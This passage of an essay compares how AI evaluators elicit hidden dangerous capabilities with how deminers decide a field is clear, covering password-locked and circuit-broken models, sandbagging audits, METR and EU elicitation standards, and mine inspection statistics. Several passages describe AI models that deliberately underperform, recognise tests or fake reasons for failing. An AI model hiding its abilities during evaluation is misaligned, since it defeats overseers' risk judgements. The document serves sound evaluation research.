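*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to make a password-locked model. The researchers collect a strong and a weak answer to each problem, usually by sampling from a better and a worse model. They train the model to give the strong answer when the prompt contains the password and the weak answer when it does not. In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contains a wrong password, so that the model learns to give strong answers only for the right one.

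A natural measure of success is the share of the hidden performance that an elicitation method recovers:

*R* = (*E* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

Here *W* is the locked model's score, *S* is its score with the password, and *E* is its score after elicitation without the password. If *W* is 20%, *S* is 60% and *E* is 50%, elicitation has recovered 75% of the hidden performance.

In the 2024 experiments, further training on a few good demonstrations often fully recovered the locked ability. Training on one task could also unlock abilities on other tasks, even those locked with a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards the better answers, still often worked. The models in these experiments were much weaker than today's.

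Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tried a wider range of methods on harder controls. They hid the ability in some of their models with circuit breaking, the training method that O'Brien and colleagues used to disrupt a model's processing of harmful text. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only further training recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who relied on prompting would have found the circuit-broken models' ability in the first task and missed it in the second.

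In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave evaluators five models without saying which had been trained to underperform. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models to full performance. It also improved some of the ordinary models, so evaluators could not identify the underperforming ones by a rise in score.

Across these experiments, further training was the most dependable method, and prompting worked only on some tasks. Failing to find a dangerous capability is therefore much stronger evidence of its absence when the evaluator has trained the model on the dangerous task or a close proxy than when they have only prompted it.

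### From recovery to detection probability

The detection probability is the share of dangerous control models that the whole procedure places above the danger threshold. It depends on the threshold as well as the recovery rate. In the example above, elicitation raised the score to 50% when the true figure was 60%. If the threshold is 45%, the evaluators correctly conclude that the model is dangerous, but if it is 55%, they clear a dangerous model despite recovering three quarters of its hidden performance.

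To estimate that share, evaluators need many control models. Asking one locked model a thousand questions gives a precise recovery rate for that model, but it is only one trial of whether the method can unlock a model. If evaluators detected the hidden capability in each of 20 independently made controls, the 95% lower bound on the detection probability would be 86%. Twenty copies of one model with different passwords would provide much less evidence, because a method that unlocks one will probably unlock the rest.

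The controls should also vary in strength. A model far above the threshold will fail the safety test even if elicitation is poor, so its result gives little evidence about how the test handles the models that are hardest to classify. Evaluators would learn more from several controls just above the threshold, for the same reason that Gaal buries mines near the limit of detection. They should report the results separately for each level of strength, as detector trials do for each depth.

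### Taught or brought out?

Researchers know that a locked model had the ability before elicitation began, but training might have taught a real model something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. They propose to distinguish them by how much information the model has to absorb from the training examples.

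To measure this, the researchers show the model the examples one at a time. Before training on each example, they record the model's loss, which is larger the less probable the model thought the correct answer was. They then compare these losses with the finished model's average loss on new examples:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

EDL stands for excess description length, ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average loss. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

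Suppose two models start by guessing on four-choice questions, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.2 bits. The first model stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops straight to 0.2, so its EDL is 10 × 1.8, or 18 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.9 bits, so its EDL is about 900 bits. The difference suggests that training brought out an ability the first model already had but taught the second something new.

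The measure depends on the training method, and a model may improve quickly at first only because it has learned the answer format. Donoway and colleagues develop the idea with mathematics and toy examples, which do not supply a cut-off for a dangerous capability in a real model. The measure is still useful for judging risk, because people with little data or computing power could bring out an ability that requires only a few examples.

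### Does the result carry over to a real model?

A planted capability may be easier to recover than a natural one. The researchers trained a model that could do the task to behave as if it could not. The original skill may remain almost intact, so a small amount of training restores it. A model with a natural latent ability may have learned every step of an attack without ever having combined them, and evaluators might need better tools and much more effort to get a working result. A detection probability measured on locked models would then overstate the chance of finding a natural capability.

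It could also be too low, because researchers design the lock to resist ordinary prompts, while an untested ability in a real model may need only a clearer question or more attempts. The circuit-broken models were harder to unlock than the ordinary password-locked ones, and nobody knows which kind is closer to natural cases.

Deminers have a smaller version of this problem with imitation mines. Gaal's team measured the PMA-2 side by side with a substitute made for trials and found that, in air, detectors picked up the real mine from about 9 mm further away. The substitute therefore makes a detector look slightly worse than it is. AI evaluators can make a similar comparison when earlier tests turn out to have missed an ability in a real model. They can rerun those tests on that model and check whether the recovery rates match those for locked models.

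The evaluators' behaviour can also inflate the result. If they know a model has a hidden ability, they have a reason to keep trying until it appears. With a real model, they may take an early failure as confirmation that there is nothing to find. To measure how well the procedure works in practice, a developer could mix locked models in with real ones without telling the evaluators which are which.

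Unlike a mine, a model may recognise a test and underperform. If the controls never do this, the detection probability measured on them is too high. The correction is the same as for a search that may not have worked at all. If there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model hides its ability throughout the evaluation, a measured detection probability of 90% falls to 63%. Running more tests may not solve this problem. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits the total information from any number of tests.

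## When a search has been thorough enough

An evaluator who has measured the detection probability of a search still has to decide when to stop, because another week of work might always find something. Deminers have a written rule for this, which tests both whether the search would have found a mine and whether more searching would be worth the effort.

### The release criterion and all reasonable effort

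The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) sets the criterion for releasing land in its standard IMAS 07.11. A team that found no evidence of contamination must have made efforts that "could reasonably have been expected to find evidence of contamination" if there were any. A team that did find contamination must have made efforts that could be expected to find and remove all of it, within the specified limits. A team that searched for plastic mines with a detector that cannot register them fails this criterion, however long it worked.

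The same standard defines "all reasonable effort" as the minimum acceptable level of effort. A team has reached it when committing more resources would be "unreasonable in relation to the results expected". This definition was in the standard by February 2019, and the technical note *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* repeated it unchanged in 2021.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose that one search of a field costs $2,000 and has a 90% chance of finding mines if they are there, that repeated searches miss independently, and that the authority values finding a mine before someone steps on it at $1 million. Another search is worth its cost as long as

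*p* × *d* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the field still has mines, *d* the detection probability, *V* the value of finding them and *c* the cost of the search. In a field with a prior probability of 50%, a second search is worth about $82,000, a third about $8,900 and a fourth about $900. The cost test therefore requires three searches. In a field with a prior of 0.1%, even the first search is worth only $900, so the cost test requires none. An authority that simply demanded a 90% chance of detection would require one search in each field.

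In practice, the records and testimony behind such a low prior would also count as effort, so the team might properly cancel the second field without using instruments. The conflict is harder to avoid when no affordable method works. In the Croatian bauxite soil, for example, most of the detectors tested missed about half of the PMA-2 mines at 7 cm. If the only alternative were to dig up and sift a whole hillside, an authority might call further effort unreasonable, even though the search so far could easily have missed a mine.

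UNMAS partly closes this gap by also defining effort as reasonable when someone can show by reason or logic that it would have discovered contamination. UNMAS also limits what cost can justify. Land that matters to few people can wait longer for a search, but a team may not release it for that reason alone. The technical note adds that difficult terrain and complicated devices are not valid reasons to stop, though nearby fighting can justify a delay.

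For a claim of absence, the detection test has to take priority. Running out of money is a good reason to stop searching, but it isn't evidence that the field is empty, and the authority can always leave the land on its list. Similarly, a developer that runs out of money can stop testing and give up the inability argument.

### Defining "reasonable" in advance

One objection is that "reasonable" is too vague. The technical note uses a dictionary definition, "in accordance with reason", and adds that reasonable effort is therefore based on evidence. Two honest surveyors could accept this definition and still stop at different points, and a team behind schedule would have a motive to stop early.

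UNMAS says each national authority must define the criteria, with the agreement of operators, landowners and land users. For example, the Sri Lanka National Mine Action Centre's *SLNMAS 04* (2024) defines what counts as reasonable effort for land release in that country. Once the criteria are written down, an inspector can check whether a team met them. They also matter if a mine turns up later, because an organisation's main legal defence is that it followed the agreed process.

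The technical note offers three sample criteria for reducing land after a technical survey. The table adds the chance that a survey meeting each criterion would find a single isolated mine, assuming that every search finds 90% of the mines it passes over and that repeated searches miss mines independently of each other.

| Sample criterion | Chance of finding one isolated mine |
|---|---|
| A tiller over the whole area, then another clearance method over the whole area | 99% |
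| One mine detection dog over the whole area | 90% |
| Manual clearance of at least 25% of the area | 22.5% |

The last figure looks alarming, but few minefields contain a single mine. If *k* mines lie scattered at random and deminers find every mine in the quarter they search, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.75ᵏ

This comes to 25% for one mine, 76% for five and 94% for ten. If soldiers laid the mines in long rows, a few well-placed lanes across the area would almost certainly cross a row. Searching a quarter of the ground can meet the release criterion where an army laid a regular minefield, but falls far short of it where somebody left one mine beside a path. Since UNMAS requires the same confidence in all released land, an authority has to know what kind of contamination to expect before it adopts the 25% rule.

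The rule for when to stop searching can also depend on what the team finds. The technical note describes a fictional Country C, contaminated by cluster munitions, where survey teams search boxes of 50 by 50 metres. Four searchers spend about half an hour per box checking whether it is contaminated. Clearance teams then remove the munitions and keep searching for a set "fade-out" distance beyond the outermost ones, so a find near the boundary extends the search. The authority chose the distance by studying where submunitions lay.

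### When the criteria are wrong

Writing down a criterion in advance does not make it good. The technical note illustrates this with other fictional countries, which GICHD based on experience in real ones.

In Country A, deminers found no mines in over 60% of the areas they cleared over five years, and the share was not falling. Managers thought it reasonable to expect more empty sites than usual, because soldiers had scattered the mines thinly and surveyors could not easily tell where. The national authority still decided that 60% was too high and that the surveys must be poor. It reviewed old records and tested drones and new machines to find the mined areas more precisely.

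Country A also reviewed how deep its deminers dug. They had been investigating every signal to 25 cm, but 99% of the mines they found were within 10 cm of the surface, so the authority reduced the depth to 15 cm. In Country D, machines excavated to 30 cm although deminers had found no mine below 20 cm. Managers refused to change the rule because they feared being blamed for missing a deeper mine. Land release slowed, and the country later had to ask for more time to meet its treaty obligations.

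The technical note presents Country A as good practice and Country D as poor practice. This seems right on the whole, but depth records are biased towards shallower digging, because deminers who stop at 25 cm will not find mines at 40 cm even if some are there. The records can justify a change from 25 cm to 15 cm, because deminers had searched the ground in between, but they are not evidence that there are no mines below 25 cm. An evaluator has the same problem with a record of which prompts and tools have worked so far, since it contains only methods that somebody tried.

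The technical note calls for documents covering the whole process so that others can check the decision to stop. These include the national criteria, the operator's procedures, staff training, equipment tests, progress logs with the key decisions, and inspection reports. At handover, the operator also supplies the area and depth searched, a summary of the equipment and procedures used, and maps of everything found. An inspector who disagrees with the decision can then see which step to dispute.

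### Published standards for elicitation

For AI models, the equivalent of searching the ground is elicitation. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published example guidelines with an explicit stopping rule. Evaluators improve the model's performance on a set of practice tasks and later measure it on separate test tasks. During practice, they study each failure and sort it into one of three types:

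- Spurious failures have an easy fix and reveal little about ability. The model refuses the task, for example, or a software bug cuts off its instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix that may cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that checks every step might run out of tokens, but one that checks less would make more mistakes on other tasks.

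Evaluators may stop practising once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they may also stop after dealing with the five most important ones. On the test tasks, they must still correct any spurious failure or count that run as a success.

The five-cause limit reduces the work evaluators must do, but it lets them stop while fixable problems may remain. To compensate, METR asks them to sign declarations that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough to cover the gains that more elicitation, scale or time would bring. METR also suggests checking these declarations later, either by having another team try to beat the result or by comparing the projected performance with what the model eventually achieves.

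METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as expected.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. The code's appendix on elicitation, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires methods that are at least state of the art and minimise under-elicitation. The methods must also match the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model.

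Requiring evaluators to match the attacker is close to the deminers' release criterion. In Redwood Research's version of the idea, the evaluator stands in for a dangerous user, and the test puts an upper limit on the risk only if the evaluator is at least as dangerous as that user. Requiring "state of the art" methods is weaker, because it compares a developer's methods with the best that others use. If the whole field is bad at eliciting some capability, a developer can use the best available methods and still miss it.

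The table compares METR's guidelines with the code on points that a stopping rule has to settle.

| | METR | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Very different scores on the same task are a warning sign | Adapting computation and rate limits is an example of a suitable measure |
| Tools | The best available, with at least a command line, step-by-step reasoning and a way to manage long tasks | Suited to likely attackers and expected use |
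| Further training | At least basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent | An example of a suitable measure |
| Expert time | Enough to deal with the main failures | Staff and computation appropriate to the risk |
| Safety margin | Evaluators declare that it is sufficient | Must allow for under-elicitation, later improvements and the accuracy of similar past assessments |

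Neither column gives a number that an inspector could check. Where the code says "appropriate", the developer proposes the standard and the EU's AI Office judges it. The developer must still justify its decision, including the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also keep a description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release. Most of this goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

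The two columns also treat further training differently. METR's approach seems better, because in the experiments with password-locked models, training recovered hidden abilities more dependably than prompting did. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist on an online forum, is even further from METR's approach and calls training on similar tasks a "bonus", but an evaluator who omits it skips the method most likely to find a hidden ability.

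### What developers and researchers report

Some developers report how many attempts they allowed a model on individual tests. In its November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had reported results with five attempts per question on a virology test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI allowed GPT-5 12 attempts at cyber challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50.

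The result of a search can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, a 46% chance in 12 and a 92% chance in 50. Five attempts may be right if an attacker could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one, because extra answers would then be of little use. But a hacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again, so five attempts may be too few when testing for hacking ability.

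OpenAI also mentioned custom training, including versions of the model without refusals, but did not say which evaluations used them. The Institute's comparison lists no elicitation measures for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have taken some, but outsiders cannot judge whether they did enough.

Developers' safety policies seldom fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more in practice. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Nobody can hold a developer to such wording the way a national demining authority can hold an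 operator to the 25% rule.

Academic studies are usually even less informative. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used an AI model to analyse 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. They could retrieve the full text of 4,766. Among these, 72% described the prompting strategy, but only 18% gave the date of the test. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6% disclosed whether it had access to any. Of those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21% disclosed whether it was on.

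Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, disclosed every setting that applied. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in early 2026. Just over half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested.

These were not tests of dangerous capabilities, and a missing detail does not mean that the researchers chose a poor setting. Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best available, but the data did not support this. Their results do show that readers can rarely tell what a reported failure covers. In demining, by comparison, land is not released unless the completion report states the depth searched and the detector used.

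Losses from poor settings can also compound. If nine settings each retain 90% of a model's performance and their effects are independent, the model retains only 39% overall. Gringras and Salahshoor start with a well-equipped Claude model that scored 80.8% on a software benchmark, and estimate that nine successive downgrades would reduce its score to about 10%. They had direct measurements for only three of the downgrades, and each of those also involved a switch to an older model, so the example shows how losses could accumulate but doesn't establish their size.

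### A stopping rule for one capability

A developer could combine these ideas into a rule that an outsider can check. The draft rule below is for the technical non-expert in the cyber template, who has $1,000 to spend on an attack. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Define the claim. The model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts to break into simulated company networks that would take a human expert about ten hours. Evaluators reserve 59 such networks for the final test and build others for practice.
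2. Check the method. Evaluators apply the entire procedure to 20 independently made control models with a hidden ability just above the threshold. If they miss one, they improve the procedure and start again with new controls.
3. Elicit. On the practice networks, they remove the model's refusals, train it on similar attacks, give it the best public tools and allow ten times as many tokens as $1,000 would buy today. They fix every spurious failure and try to fix the real ones.
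4. Fade out. When the practice score stops rising, they run three more rounds, one with new prompts and agent software, one with new training data and one with a larger token budget. People who did not work on the earlier rounds run these. If any round raises the average share of attack steps completed by more than two percentage points, the count returns to zero.
5. Test. They run the best setup once on each reserved network and read every failed run. They correct spurious failures and repeat those runs, or count them as successes. The claim passes only if the model never succeeds.
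6. Report. They publish the settings, the number of rounds and the reasons for each failure. If time or money runs out before the test, they report that the search was inconclusive.
7. Set an end date. The claim lapses after a year, or earlier if a new public tool raises the practice score by more than two points.

The final test needs 59 networks because a model with a 5% success rate would fail on all of them only 4.8% of the time. Detecting 20 controls gives a lower bound of 86% on the probability of detection. At that bound, a clean result would reduce a 10% prior probability that the model has the capability to 1.5%, provided that real models behave like the controls.

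Under this rule, the evaluators stop after three rounds without improvement because they cannot search forever, and they test 59 networks because each one takes work to build. With a threshold of 10%, they would need only 29. A developer who saves money by raising the threshold has to change the published claim, so readers can see the difference.

The fade-out step is the most likely to fail. On the AI Security Institute's cyber range, no model completed the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who raised the limit from 10 million to 15, 20 and 25 million, and counted only completed attacks, would have seen three rounds without improvement and stopped just too soon. Scoring partial progress makes this mistake less likely, because a higher limit may let the model complete more steps even if it doesn't finish the attack, but it doesn't help if a missing tool blocks the first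 step.

### The search space has no map

The largest difference between demining and searching a model for a dangerous capability is that a field has known boundaries. A team can divide it into squares, search each one and record what share it has covered. The 25% rule makes sense because the team can identify the other 75%.

Evaluators cannot measure what percentage of the ways to elicit a capability they have tried. They can vary the prompt, the tools, the training data, the number of attempts and the time allowed. Ten such settings with five options each give nearly ten million combinations, and these include only the options that someone has thought of. METR warns that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve.

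Distance from the last find is also much less informative when testing a model than when clearing mines. Mines often lie in rows and the contents of a cluster bomb land near one another, so a deminer has physical reasons to expect fewer explosives further away. A small change of wording can turn a model's failure into success, so a run of failures with similar prompts gives less assurance that the next one will fail too.

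Statistics can help a little. Suppose evaluators try ten methods, each devised independently, and none improves the model's score. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such method would improve it is 26%. After 30 failures, the bound is 9.5%. These bounds hold only if the next method comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so they don't cover methods devised by a criminal with different skills or an engineer with next year's software.

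Deminers also lack a complete map of where the explosives are. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* warns that explosives may turn up where nobody suspected them, that landslides can move them and that some equipment cannot detect them. A team that has searched every square may therefore still have missed a mine. But it can report which squares, depth and types of mine it covered, and the authority can restrict the land's use accordingly. An AI evaluator can also report which methods were tried, but cannot restrict attackers to those methods.

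Evaluators can't try every method of eliciting a capability, but they can partly make up for this by studying why the model fails. If a model fails 50 attacks because it misunderstands the same network protocol each time, any new method will have to supply that knowledge or find a way around it. Evaluators can then explain the protocol in the prompt and see whether the model completes the attack. If it still fails at a later step, that is evidence that other ways of supplying the same knowledge would fail too, including ones nobody has invented yet. If it succeeds, they know what help an attacker would need to give it. This works only if the model is trying to succeed, because a model that underperforms on purpose can also fake a convincing reason for failing.

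## How deminers estimate what a search has left behind

Once deminers stop searching a field, the people who will use it may want to know how much danger remains. The first United Nations standards for humanitarian demining required deminers to find and remove 99.6% of the mines in an area before anyone could call it safe.

### The 99.6% standard

Working groups at a conference in Copenhagen first proposed international standards in July 1996, and UNMAS issued them in March 1997, according to Mansfield's *The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS)* (2001). The 99.6% figure soon attracted critics. Smith, in *Why we need standards*, recalls that the delegates agreed on it although nobody could check it. Deminers did not aim for it, because they try to find every mine for their own safety. Brown (1999), in *Mine Action*, complained that the figure had been "plucked from the air" without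 any analysis of what deminers were achieving.

Deminers can't calculate the percentage of mines they removed without knowing how many the field contained at the start. If they remove 249 mines, they meet the standard exactly if one is left and fail if two are left, but they don't know how many they missed. A trial with buried targets could give an estimate, but to show a 99.6% detection rate with 95% confidence, deminers would have to find every target in a trial with at least 748, and the result would apply only to the conditions of the trial.

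Even a correct percentage would be a poor measure of safety. Schoeck (2001), in *The Quantification of Safety and Risk*, points out that safety depends on how many mines remain, regardless of how many there were at the start. A field that began with 1,000 mines meets the standard with four left, while a field of the same size that began with ten fails with one left, even though it is safer.

Schoeck proposed using the share of the ground where a footstep would set off a mine:

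*r* = *a* × *n* / *A*

Here *n* is the number of mines left, *a* is the area around each mine that triggers it, and *A* is the area of the field. Ten mines in 10,000 m², each with a trigger area of 0.05 m², give a risk factor of 0.005%. A farmer who took 10,000 steps in random places would have a 39% chance of treading on a mine, even though someone could describe the field as 99.995% safe.

The formula still requires the number of mines left. If a search that detects 90% of mines finds 100, about ten probably remain. A second search with the same detection rate should leave one on average. But if each of the ten has an independent 10% chance of being missed, there is a 35% chance that none remain and a 26% chance that at least two do. Schoeck therefore warned against applying average detection rates to a field with only a few mines left.

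UNMAS began to review the standards in October 1999 and replaced them in October 2001. *Why is Humanitarian Mine Action a world apart from military demining?* (Smith, 2016) quotes the newer definition of clearance, which contains no percentage and requires deminers to deal with all the hazards within the specified limits.

Nobody can confirm that all the mines are gone by looking at a finished field, so national authorities mostly check how the deminers work. They approve an organisation's procedures before it starts and visit its teams while they search. UNMAS's *Quality Management in Mine Action* (2016) extends this approach to survey as well as clearance. Lebanon also starts by checking how the work is done, according to LMAC's *Monitoring Mine Action Organizations and Operations* (2023). These checks show an authority whether a team followed its procedures, but they don't provide an estimate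 of how many mines the team missed.

### A limit that uncleared minefields could pass

While the standards were under review, some of those involved proposed a limit on the number of mines left of about 0.3%, or three explosive devices per 1,000 m², based on the rules for factory inspection. Trevelyan (2000), in *Quality Standards for Demining*, compared this limit with records from Afghanistan and found that most minefields there had contained fewer devices than that before clearance started.

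A minefield of 10,000 m² with ten mines has a density of 0.001 mines per square metre. About half of the Afghan minefields had a lower density. The proposed limit would allow 30 mines in a field of this size, so the field would pass before anyone had cleared it.

Trevelyan derived a stricter limit from what deminers already seemed to achieve. If clearance removes 99% of the devices, it leaves an average of one mine in every ten fields like the one above. Allowing for denser minefields, Trevelyan put the acceptable level between 0.00001 and 0.0001 devices per square metre, which is 30 to 300 times as strict as the proposal. Trevelyan assumed the 99% figure, and the limit also depends on the judgement that land cleared in this way was safe enough.

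Inspectors would struggle to show that a field meets the stricter limit. At the upper end of the range, a field of 10,000 m² may contain one mine. Inspectors who search 10% of the field again have at most a 10% chance of finding that mine, and they would need to search 95% of the field for a 95% chance. They also tend to use the same method as the deminers, so they may miss the same mine.

Trevelyan proposed adding targets to the minefield during clearance. Supervisors would throw small numbered pieces of metal from a safe lane into the ground that deminers were about to search. If they threw 200 pieces and the deminers recovered them all, the supervisors could be 90% confident that the team had covered about 99% of the ground. Another 40 to 50 targets, buried at various depths, would show how deep the detectors worked. The method would measure the search as it happened and give deminers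 feedback within minutes or days. Trevelyan wanted field trials to test it.

### Inspecting a field like a batch of car parts

The standard for inspecting cleared land, IMAS 09.20, nevertheless used the factory method. It set the limit at 0.35%, slightly looser than the figure Trevelyan had criticised. GICHD's *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (2012) explains how the method works.

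The standard adapts ISO 2859, which manufacturers use to check batches of products such as car parts. An inspector treats a piece of cleared land as a batch, called a lot, and each square metre as one product. A square metre with a missed mine counts as defective. The inspector searches a random sample of the lot. The sample size depends on the size of the lot, how people will use the land and how well the demining organisation has performed before.

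Deminers must still remove every mine. The limit affects how much land inspectors have to search and find clear before they accept the lot. The table shows the requirement for a lot of 8,000 m² cleared by an organisation with a good record. The last two columns give the chance of finding at least one missed mine, assuming inspectors detect every mine in the squares they search. A lot exactly at the limit would contain 28 mines.

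| Future use of the land | Area searched | If one mine remains | If 28 mines remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, wells, housing or schools | 636 m² | 8% | 90% |
| Medium use, such as grazing | 444 m² | 6% | 80% |
| Little use | 334 m² | 4% | 70% |

The method is reasonably good at detecting a lot with 28 missed mines, but such a lot would be as densely mined as many minefields before clearance. Clearance is more likely to leave one or two mines, which the sample will usually miss. Inspectors must sample a larger share of a smaller lot, but even then they can easily miss a single mine. In GICHD's example, they search 339 m² of a 1,350 m² lot and have a 25% chance of finding it.

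Defects also arise differently on cleared land than in a factory batch. A badly adjusted machine may spoil products throughout a batch, so a sample is a good guide to the rest. A missed mine often has a local cause, such as one careless deminer or a boundary in the wrong place, so missed mines can lie close together. Inspectors are then more likely to miss them all if they search in clusters of up to 30 m², as they may, instead of picking single square metres. For the grazing land, they would search 15 of about 267 clusters. If the 28 missed mines all lay within four of the 267, the chance of finding any would fall from 80% to 21%.

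The standard discourages inspectors from choosing where to look, because their choices could bias the result. GICHD argues that inspection should not be purely random, since mines are more likely in some places than others. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how many mines remain across the lot, but a targeted sample is more likely to find them.

### About six mines in seven million square metres

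GICHD studied inspections of cleared land in Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Bosnia, Colombia, Croatia and Jordan. It labelled the countries A to F in its results to avoid unfavourable comparisons. None of the six followed the international standard exactly. Country A never inspected more than 5% of a site and let the organisation that had cleared the land do the inspecting. Inspectors in Country B found their national rules so complicated that they ignored them and sampled 1%, while those in Country E sampled 23%.

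In 2010, inspectors in five of the countries searched again about 7.1 million m² of land, at an estimated cost of $5.9 million. GICHD reports that they found 5.7 mines, a fraction because the figures for two countries are yearly averages. The total also includes two finds in Country D, although GICHD says these were not mines and left that country's land out of the area searched. Without these finds, the total is 3.7, and the cost per mine rises from about $1 million to $1.6 million.

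GICHD concluded that the deminers had done their work well. If the land had been at the 0.35% limit, inspectors with perfect detection would have found about 25,000 mines. At Trevelyan's much stricter levels, they would have found between 71 and 710. Even if the inspectors noticed only half the mines they passed over, 3.7 finds imply about one missed mine per million square metres.

The other possible explanation is that the inspections were unlikely to find what the deminers had missed. The few finds give no information about mines that neither group could detect. In Country A, inspectors found eight missed mines from 2004 onwards, while 58 mines and other explosive items turned up between 1998 and 2010 on land already handed over.

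Both explanations can be partly right. The combined result is good evidence that the inspected land had few detectable mines on average, but an authority learns very little about a particular field from a clean inspection. If 2% of fields contain one missed mine and inspectors search 5% of each field, a field that passes still has a 1.9% chance of containing a mine.

GICHD's consultants calculated that, under the standard's rules for rejecting land, the best plan was not to sample. *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* (Ekenberg, Fasth and Larsson, 2018) also found that sampling adds little confidence and that programmes could save a lot of money by changing their practice. GICHD recommended keeping inspection as an option, mainly for organisations with poor records.

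All six countries wanted to keep some form of inspection because they believed that deminers work more carefully when they expect a check. The number of mines inspectors find can't measure this benefit, because if deminers are more careful, they leave fewer mines to find. Some national rules also still include sampling. *Annex B to Article 4 Extension Request SWP 02.02* (2020), for example, lists it alongside accreditation and monitoring.

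### Keeley's "six sigma" boundary

More recent proposals use records to estimate residual risk instead of inspecting the ground again. Keeley, a consultant and former British Army bomb disposal officer, published one in 2026 on the fade-out distance, which is how far deminers search beyond their last find.

Deminers would record the position of every item and calculate the distances between them. They would then set the fade-out distance using the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how much the distances vary. If items were 10 m apart on average with a standard deviation of 4 m, a boundary six standard deviations above the mean would be 34 m from the last find. Keeley argues that the chance of an item lying beyond such a boundary is less than one in a million, a risk he says the nuclear and insurance industries widely accept.

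If the distances between mines follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), six standard deviations are more than enough. Only about two distances in a billion would lie further from the mean, and about 4.9 standard deviations would achieve one in a million. But the distances may not follow a bell curve, and for an unknown distribution the only guarantee is that no more than one in 36 will lie beyond six standard deviations. Confirming a rate of one in a million directly from records would take about three million distances without an exception, by the rule of three.

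Keeley cites "one in a million" as a tolerable level of risk per year, but in the calculation it is the chance that an explosive item lies outside a boundary. To convert one into the other, an authority would need to know how many items there were and how often people disturb the ground outside the boundary.

Keeley acknowledges that the method does not suit places where somebody laid only one or two mines. Before anyone uses it elsewhere, researchers need to check whether real finds fit the expected pattern. Some programmes may lack adequate records of where they found each item. Keeley also wants to use the method to set boundaries after searches by dogs, but this requires better data on how many mines dogs detect.

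Keeley applies the same threshold to casualties nationwide. Laos has almost eight million people, so a yearly risk of one in a million would mean about eight casualties a year. It had 47 in 2023. The target falls to three if the population includes only the seven provinces that had casualties. The national target counts people who live far from any explosives as exposed, which makes the same number of accidents look more acceptable.

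### Putting a price on the remaining risk

Valentine and Hartung (2025), in *Applying the FAIR Model to Quantify Residual Risk in Humanitarian Land Release*, borrow a method from computer security. FAIR stands for Factor Analysis of Information Risk. For released land, the basic calculation is

expected yearly loss = *F* × *V* × *M*

where *F* is how often people encounter a missed device in a year, *V* is the chance that an encounter causes an explosion and injury, and *M* is the cost of an accident.

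Economists put a cost on a death by estimating the value of a statistical life from how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. A survey in rural Cambodia produced a value of about $400,000. Earlier studies had counted only lost income, about $2,000 over a lifetime. If an area has an expected 0.001 deaths a year, the higher value gives an expected loss of $400 a year, which an authority can compare with the cost of more clearance.

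*F* is the hardest input to obtain because it depends on the number of missed devices. Valentine and Hartung suggest using accident rates from similar places, and ranges where data are poor. For example, if the yearly chance of a fatal accident is between 0.1% and 1%, and the value of a life is between $100,000 and $500,000, the expected loss is between $100 and $5,000 a year. Although the highest estimate is 50 times the lowest, even a loss of $5,000 a year would not justify spending $500,000 on further clearance.

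The paper's worked cases use hypothetical figures. In one, a country that has finished clearing its known minefields expects one casualty every two years. If each casualty is valued at $500,000, the expected loss is $250,000 a year. A response team that reduced this to $50,000 would be worth up to $200,000 a year. The paper also suggests a small team that would cost $300,000, which is more than the entire loss it is meant to prevent. Readers can spot this problem only because the paper gives its figures.

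### Deciding what risk is tolerable

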